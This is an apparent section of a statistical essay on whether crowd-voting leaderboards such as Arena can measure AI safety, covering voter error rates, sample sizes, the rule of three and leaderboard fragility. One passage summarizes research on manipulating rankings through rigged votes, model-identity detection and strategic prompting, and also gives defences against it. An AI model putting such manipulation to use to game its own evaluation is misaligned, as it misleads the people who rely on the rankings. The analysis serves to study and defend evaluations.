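Some evidence suggests that people can judge safety and helpfulness separately. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared a model trained to refuse risky requests with one trained to give as much help as it safely could. Human reviewers rated the answers for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The refusing model scored nearly as well as the other on safety (0.87 against 0.90) but had a much lower win rate on helpfulness (0.30 against 0.53). However, these reviewers were working on a research project,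 and casual visitors to a website may take less care.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result. In the study, 480 people rated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses, including on how ethically appropriate the response was. The style of the response, which ranged from full help to flat refusal, explained about 22% of the variation in those ethics ratings, while whether the user meant harm explained 0.04%. Flat refusals got the worst reactions of any style, and giving general information without the actionable details cut negative perceptions by more than half. Even when asked about ethics, people responded mainly to how the system behaved towards the user.

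Neither study asked people to find a rare failure among thousands of sound answers. Asking voters directly about safety probably makes them penalize refusals less, but a site that relies on this should expect tone to keep influencing the votes.

### Why rare failures need very accurate voters

Even if a site solves both problems, so that its voters can see all the evidence and consider only safety, they will still miss some failures and wrongly flag some sound answers. A voter's sensitivity is the probability of flagging an answer that failed, and their specificity is the probability of passing an answer that is sound. A voter who catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, which would be impressive for an anonymous voter.

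If this voter judged 100,000 answers from a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, they would catch 90 of the 100 failures but also flag 2% of the 99,900 sound answers, which is 1,998 false alarms. Only about 4% of the 2,088 flagged answers would be actual failures.

If the same voter judges 100,000 answers from a second system that fails once in 10,000 uses, the voter catches 9 of the 10 failures and raises about 2,000 false alarms. The voter therefore flags 2.09% of the first system's answers and 2.01% of the second's. The first system fails ten times as often, but the voter flags it only about 4% more often.

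On a site that discards ties, perfect voters would turn this tenfold difference into the 400-point lead worked out earlier. If this voter picks the unflagged answer after flagging exactly one, and votes for a tie otherwise, the voter's mistakes shrink the lead to about 7 points. The table shows how the lead changes with the false-alarm rate, assuming the voter still catches 90% of failures and makes independent mistakes on the two answers.

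| Sound answers wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are real, at 1 failure in 1,000 | Ratio of the two systems' flag rates | Safer system's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 1.04 | 7 |
| 0.2% | 31% | 1.39 | 57 |
| 0.02% | 82% | 3.8 | 232 |
| None | 100% | 10 | 400 |

Catching more failures would hardly help. If the voter caught all of them but still flagged 2% of sound answers, the ratio in the first row would stay at 1.04. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about counting posts that break a platform's rules. For rare violations, the error depends mostly on the false-alarm rate divided by the true rate. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives the same dilution for a drug-discovery classifier that sorts molecules into groups.

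If a site knows how often its voters make each kind of mistake, it can try to correct for them. Write $p$ for the true failure rate, $f$ for the flag rate, and $Se$ and $Sp$ for sensitivity and specificity. Flags come from real failures and from false alarms, so

$$f = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI judges:

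$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the first system, the numerator is 0.02088 + 0.98 − 1, or 0.00088, and the denominator is 0.88, which gives 0.001, exactly the right answer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is large, but the site subtracts two nearly equal numbers in the numerator, and this causes the problem.

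Suppose the site corrects for voters wrongly flagging 2% of sound answers, but they actually flag 2.1%. The corrected failure rate is then 2.1 in 1,000, more than double the true rate. If they actually flag 1.9%, the corrected rate is below zero. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the site would need to test its voters on about 75,000 answers already known to be sound.

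Studies that use the correction estimate the false-alarm rate from far less data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model got three wrong out of 94 pairs that it should have marked as different, for a specificity of 96.8%. With so few pairs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The researchers set the corrected figure to zero whenever the flag rate fell below 3.2%, which was sensible for their purpose. On a safety leaderboard, the same rule would give a perfect result to every system whose failures were too rare to distinguish from false alarms.

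The correction also can't recover failures when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge of customer transactions that flagged nothing in one test. The paper concludes that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people check independently.

Finally, the correction assumes that voters make the same mistakes with every system. Suppose one system fails a tenth as often as another, but voters wrongly flag 2.1% of its sound answers because its style is blunt, compared with 2% for the other system. Voters will then flag the safer system more often.

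### Estimating how reliable each voter is

Voters differ in how well they judge and, on sites where they write their own prompts, in how well they provoke failures. A site could improve its results by giving more weight to the better judges if it could identify them. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing so. It requires several people to judge the same answers, but nobody needs to know the correct verdicts in advance.

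The method starts with a guess at which answers failed, usually the majority verdict. It compares each voter's flags with that guess to estimate the voter's sensitivity and specificity, and uses the same guess to estimate the overall failure rate. It then calculates how likely each answer is to have failed, giving more weight to reliable voters. It repeats both steps, with these probabilities in place of the original guess, until the estimates stop changing.

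The weights come from Bayes' rule. A flag from a voter with sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ multiplies the odds that an answer failed by $Se/(1 - Sp)$. For the voter in the example, that is 0.90 divided by 0.02, or 45. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999, so one flag raises the probability of failure to about 4%, as before. A second flag from a voter of the same quality raises it to 67%, and a third to 99%. If the third voter passes the answer instead, the probability is 17%.

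Three good voters with independent errors can nearly eliminate the false alarms that ruin the result for one, which is a strong argument for repeated voting. A site could save effort by asking for second and third opinions only on flagged answers, but it would then never recover the failures that the first voter missed. Extra opinions still require money or patience, a trade-off that *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) examines for paid workers. Arena has no second opinions to compare because only the visitor who types a prompt votes on the answers, but a site with a fixed set of prompts could collect them.

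Rare failures make the voters' sensitivity hard to estimate. A voter who judges 1,000 answers at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 will see one failure on average. If the voter catches it, the estimated sensitivity is 100%, and if not, it is 0%. To see 20 failures, the voter would have to judge about 20,000 answers. The site can avoid this by adding answers it already knows are failures, but the test then measures how well voters catch the kinds of failure it thought to include.

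A shared blind spot is worse, because extra votes don't help. Suppose five people judge 1,000 answers, and 50 of the answers leak a type of account number that only one of the five knows is confidential. That person flags the 50 leaks, and the other four flag nothing. The majority verdict is that no answer failed, so the method records the expert as someone who raises false alarms on 5% of sound answers. Its estimate of the failure rate starts at zero and stays there. The true explanation, that the expert is always right and the other four miss every leak, fits the votes equally well, but the method reaches the false one because it starts from the majority verdict.

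Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, adapts the idea to pairwise votes. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), the ordinary Bradley-Terry model performs badly when the reliability of voters varies, because it treats them all alike. Crowd-BT gives each voter $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1. If $P$ is the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B, the probability that this voter picks A is

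$$\eta_k P + (1 - \eta_k)(1 - P)$$

A voter with $\eta_k = 1$ follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities, a voter with $\eta_k = \tfrac{1}{2}$ chooses at random, and a voter with $\eta_k = 0$ follows the probabilities in reverse. The computer searches for the scores and reliabilities that together make the votes most probable. It can alternate between two steps. It first holds the scores fixed and assigns higher reliability to voters who usually side with the higher-ranked system. It then holds the reliabilities fixed and refits the scores, giving reliable voters more influence. To stabilize the results when votes are scarce, Chen and colleagues added an imaginary system that wins once and loses once against every real one. Later variants also reduce the influence of voters whose choices look random, and *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026)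 compares some of them.

Crowd-BT defines a voter's reliability as agreement with the overall ranking. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses, about 2 battles in 1,000 contain a failure, and voters decide the rest on everyday quality. A voter who spots both failures therefore gets almost the same reliability score as one who misses both. Because each voter has only one score, Crowd-BT also can't distinguish voters who miss failures from voters who raise false alarms.

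A preference that most voters share can cause the same problem as a flaw that most voters miss. On Arena, ethical refusals won only 4% of their battles against normal answers. If a few careful voters consistently chose the refusals on dangerous prompts, they would disagree with almost everybody else. Crowd-BT would then score them as unreliable and reduce their influence on the prompts where their votes matter most.

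### Crowds and experts

A site could avoid some of these problems by using experts, although experts and the crowd usually agree on ordinary preferences. When Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge a sample of Arena battles again, the crowd agreed with the experts in 72% to 83% of cases, and two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. Those battles tested general quality, which often has no single right verdict, so these rates may not apply to failures such as a leak of medical records.

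In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind votes from more than 736 clinicians on the answers of 13 AI models to clinical questions. The clinicians chose the better answer and also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. This makes it possible to check whether clinicians voted for the answers they considered less harmful.

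In the 5,162 comparisons with complete ratings for harmlessness, clinicians rated their preferred answer as more harmful than the other in only 4.0% and rated the two as equally harmless in another 42.0%. Elhassan and colleagues report the sum, 46.0%, as the share of votes that carried no positive signal about harmlessness. Two safe answers should get equal ratings, so this doesn't mean that the clinicians voted badly, but something other than harm decided nearly half of the votes. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness did.

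The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, received a failing harmlessness score in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the next most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did not all receive the same cases, so we can't tell from these figures which one is safer.

Specific questions make judging more consistent. Baek and colleagues had people judge about a tenth of the agent runs using the same full records and yes-or-no criteria as the AI grader. On the safety criteria, people and the grader agreed in 191 of 192 cases in Singapore's runs and 183 of 192 in Korea's. Most disagreements were about interpretation. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a set of issue reports without revealing the secrets in them, but it read only the titles. The grader passed it because no secret got out, while the human reviewer said the run hadn't tested the agent.

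These comparisons don't measure how well a crowd would spot rare failures compared with experts. That would require both groups to judge the same answers, with known failures mixed in. But the agents' results give an idea of the accuracy required. The grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 10 of 384 safety judgments (2.6%), even though they had the full record and were answering narrow factual questions. The rate might be lower where most cases are clear-cut. If it stayed the same, 1,000 judgments that included one real failure would produce about 26 disagreements.

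## How many votes a rare difference needs, and how few can overturn it

Even with voters who never miss a failure and never flag a sound answer, a site would need many votes, because most battles would contain no failure. In the earlier example, system A fails once in 10,000 uses and system B fails once in 1,000. The number of votes needed to show that A is safer depends heavily on what voters do when neither system fails.

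The calculations here use researchers' two usual standards for such a test. A two-sided significance level of 5% means that if the systems were equally safe, the test would wrongly show a difference, in either direction, no more than 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if A is this much safer, the test will detect it 80% of the time.

### If voters can call a tie

Assume that voters always vote against a system that fails alone, and press "tie" when neither system fails or both do. The ties don't favour either system, so all the evidence about which one is safer comes from informative votes, the ones cast when exactly one system failed. If the systems fail independently, with failure rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the probability that a battle produces an informative vote is

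$$p_A(1-p_B) + p_B(1-p_A) = 0.0000999 + 0.0009999 = 0.0010998$$

or about one battle in 909. B is the system that failed in ten out of eleven of these.

If the systems were equally safe, each informative vote would be like the toss of a fair coin. A sign test calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In nine tosses, a split of 9–0 or 8–1, in either direction, comes up 3.9% of the time, under the 5% limit. A split at least as uneven as 7–2 comes up 18% of the time. A therefore has to win at least eight of nine informative votes. Since it wins each one with a probability of ten in eleven, it does so about 81% of the time.

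Nine informative votes are therefore enough. At one per 909 battles, they take about 8,200 battles to collect on average. A site that stopped at the ninth would need between 3,700 and 14,300 battles in 95% of cases.

A leaderboard could still fail to show the difference. If the site counts each tie as half a win, A leads by only 0.3 Elo points, as before, and after 8,200 battles the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.06 to 0.56. The interval excludes zero, so the site has detected the difference, but a table that rounds to whole points would give both systems the same score.

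### If voters have to choose

Now remove the tie button. Voters still catch every failure, but when neither system fails, or both do, they choose each one half the time. A's win rate is then 50.045%, the same as when each tie counted as half a win. The usual formula for the number of votes needed to distinguish this from 50% is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{0.00045^2} \approx 9.7 \text{ million}$$

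The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards, the ¼ is the variance of a fair coin toss, and the 0.00045 is A's advantage over an even split. This is about 1,200 times as many votes as the same voters needed when they could call a tie.

In about 10,700 of the 9.7 million battles, exactly one system failed, and voters get every one of these right. In the rest, they choose at random. On average, A finishes about 4,360 wins above half, while the random choices alone typically move the total by about 1,560 in either direction. The site needs all 9.7 million votes to make A's surplus 2.8 times the typical random variation.

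According to Fleisig and colleagues, Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes spread over hundreds of systems. Detecting a rare difference between two systems would take nearly twice that many votes.

A very small bias among voters would also cancel A's advantage. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. It found that users favoured the answer on the left, and favoured systems from the same developer as the earlier replies in the conversation. It added terms to its Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both. Randomly choosing which system appears on the left would average out the first bias, but the second could consistently help one system. If a bias like this lowered A's share of the votes by 0.045 percentage points, A and B would come out even however many people voted, and a slight preference for B's everyday writing would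 put B ahead.

### Counting failures instead

A tester could also skip the voting, give each system the same number of prompts and count the failures. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of tests per system as

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_B - p_A)^2} \approx 10{,}600$$

With that many tests, the tester would expect about one failure from A and eleven from B.

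This is a little more than the 8,200 battles that perfect voters needed, and each battle also produces one answer per system. The numbers differ because the formula is only approximate when failures are this scarce. If the tester applies the sign test to the failures themselves, nine failures in total are enough, and collecting them takes about 8,200 tests per system. Perfect votes therefore give about as much information as a count about which system is safer. The count also gives an estimate of each system's failure rate, although A's would be based on a single failure.

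Battles have one small advantage, which is that both systems answer the same prompt. Suppose A fails only on prompts where B fails too. Then B fails alone in 9 battles out of 10,000. Six informative votes are enough, because a fair coin gives a 6–0 split only 3.1% of the time. Collecting those six votes takes about 6,700 battles. A tester who counts failures can get the same benefit by giving both systems the same prompts.

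The table gives the cost of each approach for four pairs of failure rates.

| Failure rates of the two systems | Battles, if voters see every failure and can call a tie | Votes, if voters have to choose | Tests per system, if someone counts failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100,000 | 820,000 | 97 billion | 1.07 million |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 8,200 | 9.7 million | 10,600 |
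| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 | 820 | 97,000 | 1,060 |
| 4% and 15% | about 100 | 650 | 110 |

If both systems fail a tenth as often, counting failures directly takes ten times as much data, and so does voting that allows ties. Voting that forces a choice takes a hundred times as much.

### Where voting can work

The last row of the table is the realistic case for a site such as TSArena. Adversarial prompts can raise failure rates to several percent. If one system fails on 4% of them and another on 15%, exactly one fails in 17.8% of battles, and the safer system wins 81% of those. The test takes 18 to 20 informative votes, or roughly a hundred battles. TSArena's first 500 battles could have separated about five such pairs, provided the voters recognised the failures. Without a tie button, the test would take 650 votes, which is still a modest number for a public website.

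Voting can therefore identify a system with weak safeguards, but it is much less useful for choosing between two strong ones. If the failure rates were 4% and 5%, the same perfect voters would need about 6,700 battles, because almost as many informative votes would go to the worse system as to the better one.

Arena's policy is to list a system after at least 1,000 votes, once its rating has stabilised. That is a reasonable minimum for measuring preferences, but in 1,000 votes a system that fails once in 1,000 uses would fail only once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it wouldn't fail at all.

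### Pooling votes across many systems

A leaderboard doesn't have to settle every pair separately, because a Bradley-Terry fit also learns about A and B from their battles against other systems. The value of this indirect evidence is easy to work out when all the systems are closely matched and each pair has the same number of battles. The route through a third system, C, combines two estimates, A against C and C against B, each with its own random error. Its variance is therefore twice that of a direct comparison, which makes it worth half as much. With $M$ systems there are $M-2$ such routes, so the total evidence about A and B is worth

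$$1 + \frac{M-2}{2} = \frac{M}{2}$$

direct comparisons. On a leaderboard of 50 systems, the evidence about each pair is worth 25 times as much as its own battles.

This reduces the battles needed per pair from 9.7 million to about 390,000, but forced choice would still require far more data than counting failures. The 50 systems form 1,225 pairs, so the leaderboard would need about 475 million votes in total. Counting failures for all 50 systems would take 530,000 tests, since a tester can compare each system's count with all the others.

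Pooling also relies on an assumption that counting votes doesn't require. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of Chatbot Arena, calls it transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A would beat C. The model also requires the odds to multiply, which is a stronger assumption. If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checked this against 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for related systems. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. The figure was 1.26 for different sizes of model from one generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details alone. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order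 of the leaderboard, so it matters little to someone choosing among unrelated systems, but more to a developer comparing a new version with the old one.

Rare failures could produce the same pattern. Suppose A is an update of B that fixes nine-tenths of B's failures and introduces no new ones. A then wins every informative vote against B. But if A and B both fail independently of unrelated systems, their records against those systems imply that A should win only ten in eleven. Pooling would understate how reliable the improvement is, because it treats A's and B's failures as independent when A fails only on prompts where B also fails.

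### How few votes can overturn a result

In the 8,200 battles between A and B, nine votes decide the result. If A wins eight of them, its lead is statistically significant. If one of those eight voters had pressed the wrong button, the split would be 7–2, which is not significant. Removing one of A's wins would leave 7–1, which is not significant either, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 7% of the time. Reversing four of A's wins would put B ahead.

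Carelessness can do similar damage. Suppose that in the battles where nothing failed, one voter in 1,000 picks a winner at random anyway. This adds about eight meaningless votes, nearly as many as the real ones. If the meaningless votes split evenly, A's lead becomes 12–5, and a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time.

Rankings by ordinary preference have many more informative votes, but they are also fragile when the top systems are close. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest sets of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's winner. Testing every possible set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between the two leading systems' scores. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores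 to check the result. On a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the systems ranked 43rd and 45th.

These may have been honest mistakes. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggested in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that such voters might have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

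The most robust dataset in the study was MT-bench, where changing the winner required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Experts judged answers to its 80 carefully written questions, and Huang, Shen and colleagues think this probably explains its robustness. But MT-bench also includes only six systems, and they found that sensitivity depends on how far apart the scores are, so the quality of the votes may be only part of the reason. When the top competitors are nearly level, a few results can decide their order even if every result is recorded accurately. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, for example, was enough to swap the top two teams.

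*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the search to reversed and added votes. On the same Arena dataset, reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine changed the winner. Neither paper's figures are exact minimums. On a leaderboard of web-programming systems with 10,501 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed 179 votes to change the winner, while Huang, Shen and colleagues removed only 18.

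Two results from Oyarhoseini and colleagues make this fragility look less alarming. First, changing up to 30 votes at random, rather than choosing them deliberately, hardly affected the overall order. Second, two systems that swap places when a couple of votes change are usually too close to rank with confidence. Moving the lower system far enough above the higher one that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, reversing one vote was enough to swap the systems in 22nd and 23rd place, and reversing 12 was enough to separate them clearly in the new order. Treating overlapping intervals as ties therefore protects readers better than looking only at the ranks, although 12 is still a very small share of the votes.

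Removing a whole system can disrupt the ranking more. Deleting the most influential system, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it, changed the ranks of 28 others, one by ten places. Operators regularly retire old systems, so this can happen without anyone intending to affect the ranking.

### Dishonest votes

Someone who wants to change a ranking can choose which votes to cast, so the deliberate searches are a better guide to dishonest voting than the random ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many votes an attacker would need, using a simulated copy of Chatbot Arena and records of about 1.7 million real votes. Several of the site's developers co-wrote the paper. It first showed that an attacker could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a chosen system had written an answer, which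 defeats the anonymity that battles depend on. The simulated attacker then voted for that system whenever it appeared.

Moving the second-placed system into first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed system into first took 3,127. Systems near the bottom have fewer votes and were easier to move, and 381 votes lifted the lowest of them four places. The attacker also has to send many prompts without voting, because the chosen system appears in only a small share of battles. The 696 votes required about 45,000 prompts.

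That waste is avoidable because a vote in any battle can help a system, which rises when its close rivals lose to other systems. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) notes that with more than 190 systems on the site, only about 1% of new battles involve any particular one. By using the other battles as well, the researchers improved systems' ranks with only hundreds of new votes, including in tests on about 1.7 million historical votes.

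Fleisig and colleagues, writing in November 2026, compared this kind of strategic voting with two methods that require no dishonest votes. They used a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 systems.

Up to 10,000 strategic votes raised systems by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 systems rose by more than ten. Raising a system two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

In strategic nomination, someone enters extra systems that usually lose to the favoured system but beat its rivals. Adding ten copies of whichever existing system helped the favoured one most typically raised it by one to seven places. The largest rise was 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

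In strategic prompting, someone asks only questions that suit the favoured system and then votes honestly. With up to 10,000 such votes, Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th on Hungarian prompts, and a small Llama model rose from 38th to 23rd on Croatian ones. As few as 500 changed some ranks. Combining nomination with strategic prompting raised one system by 45 places.

These figures all come from simulations, because the researchers chose not to interfere with a live ranking. The dataset was also much smaller than Arena's main leaderboard. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so if 2,000 votes moved a model up two or three places in the simulation, the same gain would take about 100,000 on a leaderboard with 5 million votes.

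A safety ranking would be much easier to manipulate, because its resistance depends on the number of informative votes, and few of its votes would be informative. If A leads B by 8–1 after 8,200 battles, an attacker can put B ahead by voting for it in eight battles that honest voters would have called ties. Strategic prompting would be even harder to detect, because every resulting vote would be correct. For example, a developer whose system handles privacy well but resists jailbreaks poorly could send the site privacy prompts.

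### Defences and the operators' replies

The simplest defences make each vote more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that without any protection their attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the tool that recognises the chosen system. Requiring logins would force an attacker to obtain many accounts, and limiting votes per account would increase the number needed. The site could also ignore previously used prompts. An attacker would then have to prepare a new prompt for each vote at about $2.20, and the 45,000 needed to move from second to first would cost about $99,000.

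Another defence is to look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. In the same paper's tests, this caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't involve their chosen system, but missed those who copied the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly altered scores helped catch the copiers but made the ranking less accurate.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and further checks. Its operators said in the paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. An older version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* listed concerns that included Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it applied its filters more consistently, including the one for answers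 that reveal a system's identity, and reported that the rankings hardly changed. It still invites visitors to vote as often as they like.

Fleisig and colleagues knew of no existing protection against strategic nomination or prompting. They propose limiting strategic nomination by giving less weight to wins by low-ranked systems. In their tests, this reduced the largest possible rise in rank from 15 places to eight, although the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. To limit strategic prompting, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of Hungarian questions counts no more than any other group. They also recommend stopping people from viewing many battles without voting, because an attacker who can skip battles can vote only in those that help them.

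Huang, Shen and colleagues concentrate on the quality of the votes. They recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't help distinguish systems, and having someone check the crowd's judgments. Confidence ratings could help with misclicks, but a dishonest voter can claim to be certain.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that developers could gain 100 points or more by privately testing many versions of a system and publishing the best. Arena's operators replied that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. Arena has since begun marking the scores of privately tested systems as preliminary until they collect enough votes after release.

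That reply is persuasive for preferences, where every new vote helps correct a lucky start. A lucky start takes much longer to correct when failures are rare. Suppose a developer privately tests 50 versions of a system in 1,000 battles each, and each version fails on average once in 1,000 uses. About 18 versions will finish without a failure, and the developer can release one of those. Another 1,000 battles after release would reveal one failure on average, and might well reveal none.

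More votes would make a safety ranking harder to overturn. If the site collected 30 informative votes, which would take about 27,000 battles, A would typically lead by 27–3. That lead would remain significant even if someone reversed six of the votes. But adding only 24 false votes for B would erase the lead, and if each came from a different account, a filter for unusual voters would have almost no evidence for flagging them.

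Checking the votes by hand is a better defence, and it is practical because failures are rare. An expert could read the answers behind all nine informative votes in an afternoon. False accusations would be easy to reject, because the answer would contain no leak or dangerous instructions. The expert would also have to check a sample of the ties, since a dishonest voter can hide a failure by calling the battle a tie. Hidden failures take much more work to find. If voters had hidden three failures among the 8,200 battles, an expert who read 1,000 battles at random would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one.

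## What a clean record proves

An expert can check votes by hand only if there are some failures to check, and the safest systems may produce none. Suppose systems A and B each answer 500 adversarial prompts in battles, and neither fails. Voters still pick winners based on tone, length and usefulness, so the votes contain no evidence about which system is safer. A could fail once in 300 uses and B once in a billion, and A would still have a 19% chance of passing all 500 tests.

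The clean record does set an upper limit on each system's plausible failure rate. Because there were no failures, that limit depends only on the number of tests.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability $p$ on each test and the tests are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the limit, look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

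$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound. A system with a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time.

When $p$ is small, the bound is about $3/n$, because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) stated the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications.

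| Tests without a failure | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 42 | 6.9% | 7.1% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Even a system that took part in all of TSArena's roughly 42 privacy battles without failing could fail on 7% of privacy prompts.

The bound rises to about $4.7/n$ after one failure, so a tester who wants to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. It also rises with the confidence required, to $4.6/n$ for 99% confidence with no failures. Software can change the confidence level without the user noticing. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that its usual two-sided interval gives 97.5% confidence when there are no failures, since the true rate can't be below zero. For 500 clean tests, that raises the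 bound from 0.60% to 0.74%.

Upper bounds on failure rates are a poor way to rank systems with clean records. If system A has passed 3,000 tests and system B has passed 500, both without a failure, A's bound is six times lower only because A was tested more. A leaderboard sorted by these bounds would favor popular systems because they are tested more often.

Adding up several bounds also compounds the pessimism built into each, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. Suppose a system passes 42 tests in each of 12 categories. Each category has a bound of about 7%, and so does their average. But the system has passed 504 tests in total, which bounds its failure rate on an even mix of the categories at 0.6%. The average of the separate bounds is more than ten times as high because it assumes that every category's failure rate is as high as its bound.

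### Is absence of evidence evidence of absence?

If a failure would make you less confident in a system, then a test without one has to make you more confident, if only slightly. So the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which people often use to dismiss clean records, is false whenever the tests could have revealed a failure.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Suppose you know that a system fails either once in 1,000 uses or once in a million, and you consider the two equally likely. After a clean record, you multiply the odds in favour of the safer rate by

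$$\frac{P(\text{clean record at 1 in a million})}{P(\text{clean record at 1 in 1,000})} = \frac{0.999999^n}{0.999^n}$$

After 500 clean tests, the likelihood ratio in favor of the safer rate is 0.9995 divided by 0.606, or about 1.65. Even odds become 1.65 to 1, so the probability that the safer rate is the true one rises from 50% to 62%. After 3,000 clean tests, the ratio is about 20 and the probability is 95%.

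The starting odds, called the prior, matter a great deal when the record is short.

| Probability of the safer rate before testing | After 500 clean tests | After 3,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 17% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 62% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

The result also depends on which failure rates we consider. If we add a third rate, 1 in 10,000, and give all three the same prior, then after 3,000 clean tests the probability of 1 in a million is 56% instead of 95%, and the probability of 1 in 10,000 is 41%. The tests have nearly ruled out 1 in 1,000, but 3,000 tests are too few to tell the other two rates apart.

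The saying is right about tests that could never have triggered the failure. If a system leaked only from scanned documents, for example, a site that accepts only typed prompts would never record a leak, however many tests it ran. A clean record would then be equally likely under either rate, so the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 50%.

Usually nobody is sure whether the tests could have triggered the failure. In the example with two possible rates, suppose there is an even chance that they could. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would then pass 3,000 tests about 52% of the time, mostly because the tests might be useless. The probability of the safer rate reaches only 66%. More tests of the same kind could never raise it above 67%, because the ratio can never exceed 2. Even if the chance that the tests are useless is only 10%, the limit is 91%.

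Several standard starting assumptions about the failure rate are meant to be neutral, but they give different estimates. If you treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing, the expected failure rate after 500 clean tests is 1 in 502. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives 1 in 1,002. For a system used a billion times a day, the first assumption predicts about two million failures a day and the second about one million.

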